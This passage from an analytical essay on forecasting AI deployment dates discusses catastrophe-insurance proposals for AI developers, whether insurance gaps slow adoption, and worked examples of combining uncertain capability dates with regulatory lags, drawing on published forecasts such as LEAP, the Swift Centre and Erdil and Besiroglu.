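The main proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear arrangement. Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against ordinary mistakes. He thinks customers already punish companies for faulty products, while competition and overconfidence lead developers to neglect rare disasters. An insurer with its own money at risk would have a reason to inspect the developers. A developer could not meet the requirement by using an insurer it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself.

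*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared research. Dattani works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. In a fuller plan by Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by the mutual and investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The government would cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

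Insurance against severe AI accidents would be difficult to price, and premiums based on guesswork might do little to reward safer companies. The federal government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. As a smaller first step, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it ask them to do the same for severe AI accidents, without requiring anyone to buy or sell a policy.

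A mutual insurer would also have few members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the same $13 billion that the nuclear industry covers, each would owe more than $2 billion after one accident. The largest could afford it, but a new competitor probably could not. If a law required insurance that nobody sold, the requirement would have the same effect as a ban until someone offered the insurance.

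A state backstop could bring deployment forward by making developers less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance has reduced precautions in this way. The government could charge for its guarantee and set safety conditions, but it would need to judge the risk almost as well as an insurer. Trout also considers the objection that compulsory insurance could crowd out direct regulation. Insurance could help with the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as human extinction, only by preventing them, because no payment afterwards would be of any use.

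### Whether insurance is holding AI back now

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurers' withdrawal could delay the use of AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and about 60% said they had slowed the technology's introduction because of possible errors. The second figure is weaker evidence for Allen's argument than it looks, because a manager who fears that an AI will delete the customer database may not want to use it even if an insurer would pay for the damage.

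Trout and colleagues also cite an estimate by their lead author's company that American output in ten years could differ by about $200 billion depending on insurers. The company took a forecast of AI's economic benefits from the International Monetary Fund and changed the country's score for institutional readiness. It chose the size of the change itself, so the result only illustrates what insurance might be worth. Even if correct, the figure would be only about half a percent of the economy.

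Most AI now in use has no AI-specific insurance. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies that did not mention AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the kinds of AI loss seen by late 2025. In October 2026 John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He was arguing against broad AI exclusions, and few claims so far would not rule out one enormous shared loss later.

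Large companies can also pay for their own mistakes. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That sum is little more than a week of the company's revenue at its September 2026 rate. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, yet it continues to sell its models.

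A small engineering firm could not survive a mistake that cost it even a few million dollars, and many of its clients would require it to carry insurance anyway. Insurance is therefore most likely to delay the use of unsupervised AI in small professional firms like this one. It has little effect on a large company that uses AI to draft letters.

Contractors are an early test of whether missing insurance cover slows the use of AI. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% said in 2026 that AI was having a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. Their use of AI grew while insurers were filing thousands of exclusions, so the exclusions have not yet stopped it. But many contractors may not know about the exclusions, and because policies usually last a year, some will not see the new terms until they renew in late 2026. If missing cover is a serious obstacle, small contractors' use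 of AI should start to fall behind that of large ones in 2027.

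## Calculating a range for the deployment date

To estimate when an AI system will come into ordinary use, a forecaster adds the time needed for reorganisation, approval and insurance to the capability date:

deployment date = capability date + deployment lag

The deployment date is the capability date plus the lag before deployment. Its range depends on the forecasts for both and on whether long lags tend to follow early or late capability dates.

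### Adding two uncertain numbers

The hypothetical AI from earlier, which can design an office building's structure from start to finish, first exists in 2027 (30% chance), 2030 (40%) or 2040 (30%). Firms can use it without an engineer's checks one year later if building authorities accept its drawings under existing rules (50%), four years later if the authorities set up a new approval procedure (30%), or twelve years later if legislators insist on an engineer's signature and take a decade to change their minds (20%).

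If the lag does not depend on the capability date, the chance of each combination is the product of the two chances.

| Capability date | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 4 years | Lag of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 (15%) | 2031 (9%) | 2039 (6%) |
| 2030 | 2031 (20%) | 2034 (12%) | 2042 (8%) |
| 2040 | 2041 (15%) | 2044 (9%) | 2052 (6%) |

Counting from the earliest date, the chance of deployment is 15% by 2028, 44% by 2031 and 56% by 2034, so the median is 2034. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 2028 and 2044, compared with 2027 and 2040 for the capability date.

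Adding the median lag of one year to the median capability date of 2030 gives 2031, which is too early for the median deployment date because the chance of deployment by then is only 44%. The lag is never much shorter than its median but is sometimes eleven years longer, and the median doesn't reflect the length of those delays. Adding the 90th percentiles gives 2052, which is too late because a late capability date and a long lag rarely occur together. Deployment is already 94% likely by 2044. Only the averages can be added safely. An average capability date of 2032.1 plus an average lag of 4.1 years gives an average deployment date of 2036.2.

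The same thing happens with real forecasts. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated how long deliberate slowdowns, whether voluntary or compulsory, would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The median delay was about four months and the mean about eight. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no more slowing than in the recent past. The median date became seven to nine months later, a shift of about twice the median delay. When the original date is much more uncertain than the delay, the median date usually shifts by roughly the mean delay.

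### How the uncertainties combine

Variance measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If C is the capability date, L the lag and D the deployment date, then

Var(D) = Var(C) + Var(L) + 2 Cov(C, L)

The last term contains the covariance of C and L, which is positive if later capability dates tend to come with longer lags, negative if they tend to come with shorter ones, and zero if the two are independent.

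In the example, the capability date has a variance of 28.3 and the lag has a variance of 17.3. The two are independent, so their variances add to 45.6. The deployment date therefore has a standard deviation of 6.8 years, compared with 5.3 years for the capability date alone.

The larger uncertainty tends to account for most of the total, because the variances add rather than the standard deviations. If a forecaster's standard deviation is twelve years for the capability date and four years for an independent lag before deployment, the standard deviation for the deployment date is only about 12.6 years. A forecaster who is uncertain by decades about when AGI will arrive therefore gains little precision about its deployment date from knowing exactly how long certification takes.

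### When the lag depends on the capability date

An AI that arrives in 2027 would surprise legislators and frighten many engineers, so legislators might respond with strict rules. By 2040 the building authorities would have had years to prepare. We can therefore change the chances of a 1, 4 or 12-year lag to 20%, 40% and 40% if the AI arrives in 2027, and to 80%, 20% and 0% if it arrives in 2040. The chances for 2030 stay the same.

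| Capability date | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 4 years | Lag of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 (6%) | 2031 (12%) | 2039 (12%) |
| 2030 | 2031 (20%) | 2034 (12%) | 2042 (8%) |
| 2040 | 2041 (24%) | 2044 (6%) | 2052 (0%) |

The median is still 2034, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile narrows to 2031–2042. Strict rules delay the earliest arrivals but not the latest ones, so the deployment dates are closer together. The overall chances of the three lags are still 50%, 30% and 20%, so a forecaster asked only about the length of the lag would give the same answer in both cases.

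The covariance is now −9.75, so the variance of the deployment date falls to 26.1, slightly less than that of the capability date alone. Uncertain regulation can therefore make the deployment date easier to predict than the capability date.

The opposite can also happen. If the AI arrives in 2027, legislators may not have had time to pass any laws on it, while by 2040 they may have passed many. Swapping the lag probabilities for 2027 and 2040 gives the last row below.

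| Case | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date alone | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | 5.3 years |
| Lag independent of arrival | 2028 | 2034 | 2044 | 6.8 years |
| Early arrival brings longer lags | 2031 | 2034 | 2042 | 5.1 years |
| Early arrival brings shorter lags | 2028 | 2031 | 2052 | 8.1 years |

The evidence on which of these is more realistic comes mostly from thinking about pauses, which delay the capability date itself. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so early arrival prompts a very long delay. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it.

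The Swift Centre's forecasts give some support to the opposite view. Four forecasters put the chance that government-mandated slowdowns would delay TED-AI by at least a month at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest. This is weak evidence about how a given government would react to an early or a late arrival, because the two groups may disagree about politics as well as timing.

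Oscar thinks a fast approach to transformative AI would make a slowdown more urgent but leave less time to legislate, and he expects the shortage of time to matter more. His calculation nevertheless treats the delay as independent of the arrival date, so if he is right about the shortage of time, his range is probably too narrow.

Approval rules, unlike pauses, may delay deployment less if AI arrives later. The medical device record suggests that a regulator delays the first product of its kind mainly because it has not yet decided what evidence to require. If AI that can practise medicine arrives late, regulators will probably have written their criteria for weaker systems by then, so the lag between its arrival and deployment should be shorter. A forecaster could reasonably use a positive covariance between arrival date and lag for pauses and a negative one for approvals.

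### A chance that deployment never comes

None of these examples includes the possibility of a permanent ban. If there is a 5% chance that legislators permanently forbid unsigned drawings, whatever the capability date, every probability in the independent case falls by a twentieth, and the chance of deployment by 2044 falls from 94% to 89%. The 90th percentile moves from 2044 to 2052, while the 10th percentile and the median stay at 2028 and 2034.

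With a 15% chance of a ban, the 10th percentile is still 2028, but the median moves to 2039. The chance of deployment never rises above 85%, so there is no 90th percentile and the range has no upper end.

The variance formula fails here too, because there is no average date to measure from. A forecast can leave out the futures with a ban and report 2028–2044 for the rest, but it must also give the chance of a ban, because the range would be the same whether that chance was 1% or 60%.

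Few bans last for ever. If this one ended 30 years after the capability date, the 90th percentile in the 15% case would be 2060, which is a more useful answer than "never". But nobody can predict with much confidence how long a future legislature will keep a law.

### Regulation as one factor among ten

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, would arrive by 2043. They multiplied the chances of ten events. Five were technical or industrial, such as inventing the algorithms (60%) and making them cheap enough to run (16%), and these multiply to about 1%. The other five were avoiding disruptions, including regulation (70%) and war (70%), and these multiply to 38%.

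Regulation matters little to that answer. If there were no risk of it at all, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said theirs did. Critics doubted that anyone can make that adjustment properly ten times. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall probability of 11%. But success at the first step may show that AI is easier to build than it seemed, which should raise the chances of the other nine. If each of those rises to 95%, the overall probability is 50%.

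The 70% for regulation has this problem because strict rules would also slow work on algorithms and chips. If that work has succeeded on time, strict rules are less likely than they seem today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they were imagining a world on course for AGI until a disruption stopped it. The chance of such a disruption is a coherent thing to estimate, but it is hard to estimate without also counting some of the same regulation in the technical steps.

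Critics also objected that the list included only obstacles, when an international race could speed AI up as much as a war could slow it down. One critic gave three such accelerating events a 5% chance each and assumed that any one would be enough, which raised the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% figures were only illustrative, but a method is not very informative if adding three unlikely events raises its estimate 35-fold.

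Another weakness of a single factor for regulation is that it suits only one deadline. In the independent building example, the AI has a 70% chance of existing by 2030 but only a 15% chance of being in ordinary use, so the lag multiplies the chance by about 0.2. The multiplier is 0.8 for 2035 and 0.85 for 2043. It changes because a five-year delay makes the AI miss the deadline if it would otherwise arrive just before it, but not if it would arrive ten years earlier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated their 70% factor for regulation only for 2043.

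### Regulation as an obstacle to explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that could replace most human labour would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and examined nine objections. They judged that regulation might delay such growth but was "unlikely" to prevent it.

They describe three ways governments could slow AI's effect on the economy: restricting large training runs, forbidding AI to work unsupervised in places such as hospitals and courtrooms, and using copyright law to keep data from developers. All three restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, but the gains from breaking them would be enormous, and cheaper training would make them harder to enforce.

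The closest precedent they find is Britain's ban on exporting the machinery of the Industrial Revolution and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had abandoned the policy by the 1840s. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has real effects but is sometimes evaded, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

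That comparison is persuasive for building powerful AI, since a country that holds back may fear a rival's army, but less so for many specific uses. No country gains a military advantage when its neighbour's hospitals require human doctors, and nuclear power shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for a long time when its benefits are only economic.

Erdil and Besiroglu respond that growth does not require every use of AI to be legal. If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and AI did the rest almost without limit, all workers could move to the reserved tasks. Each of those tasks would then have four times as many workers, so output would at least quadruple. They calculate an eightfold rise under a cautious assumption about how far one kind of output can replace another. This ignores the years people would need to retrain, but it suggests that AI could transform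 the economy while some professions remained closed to it.

The chance that at least one of several obstacles prevents explosive growth depends on how closely the obstacles are linked. If nine obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing it, and they were independent, the combined chance would be 61%. If a single cause produced either all of them or none, it would be 10%. A common cause is plausible, because if AI turns out to be less valuable than growth models imply, firms will automate more slowly and regulators will meet less resistance. The parts of a deployment lag may also be linked, so a use of AI that is slow to win approval may be slow to attract insurers and customers.

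Overall, they estimated that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. A ten-year legal delay hardly matters over that period, but it matters a great deal to a firm planning its next decade. They leave open whether delays shrink as a technology becomes more valuable. If delays do shrink, approval times for heart stents would be a poor guide to those for AI that could replace most workers.

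### What LEAP's panel expects governments to do

In Wave 8 of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary mentions the question but doesn't report the answers, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the panel's late date comes from regulation.

In the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The American order of June 2026 did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the two models.

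The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, so its members typically expect governments to start blocking releases about twenty years before AGI. Those who expected a restriction soon thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI already had dangerous abilities. Others thought companies' own restraint would make state action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release. If governments do regulate use instead, most of the delay will come separately in each industry.

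The forecast estimates when a first restriction would begin but not how long it would last, which matters more to a deployment date. The Swift Centre's forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the probability that a one-year delay caused by deliberate slowing would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they had different views on how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to a pause.

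Several of them thought that a long delay would need government action, which an AI-caused catastrophe would make more likely. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 30% chance by 2035, so a forecaster should probably include some scenarios in which the rules tighten suddenly.

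A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same delay twice. The AI Futures Project's dates don't include the chance of a pause, so the forecaster has to add it, but LEAP's 2050 estimate may already allow for pauses and restrictions on release. With either date, the forecaster still has to add the time that hospitals or banks need to start using the product after it goes on sale.

### One capability, many deployment dates

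A calculation for AI in general would mislead even if it were accurate, because the lag before deployment differs between uses. Software usually needs no approval, while medical AI needs clinical evidence and driverless lorries need a long safety record.

Suppose that a single model, built in 2028, came into ordinary use in 2029 for software, 2034 for medicine and 2039 for lorries. The average date, 2034, would be five years too late for software and five years too early for lorries.

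Forecasts that cover every occupation depend on the slowest ones. If each of twenty occupations had an independent 90% chance of deployment within ten years, the chance of deployment in all twenty would be only 12%. A forecaster could therefore expect almost every occupation to change quickly and still give a very late date for the last one.

The deployment date also varies by country. Suppose five countries each have an independent 30% chance of allowing AI doctors by 2032. The chance that at least one allows them is 83%, and the chance that all five do is 0.2%. Regulators copy each other, so the true figures would be closer together, but it could still be likely that some country allows AI doctors by 2032 and unlikely that a given country does.

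A useful forecast therefore names the use, the place and the level of use that counts as ordinary. For the building example it might concern the year when half of new office buildings in Texas have a structural design that no engineer has checked. It should then give a separate range for each assumption about the law. With the lag independent of the capability date, the example gives these:

| What the law does | Chance | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
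|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules accept the AI's drawings | 50% | 2028 | 2031 | 2041 |
| Authorities create a new approval procedure | 30% | 2031 | 2034 | 2044 |
| Legislators insist on an engineer's signature for years | 20% | 2039 | 2042 | 2052 |

Each row still covers 13 years, because a forecaster who knows the law does not know when the AI will exist. A reader who disagrees about the politics can change the probability of each row without changing its dates. Someone who thinks the signature rule is 40% likely, existing rules 40% and a new procedure 20% gets an overall median of 2039 instead of 2034. If Texas did create a new procedure, the forecaster could drop the other two rows and give 2031–2044 without reconsidering when the AI will arrive, unless the law's early or late passage indicated how fast the technology was moving.
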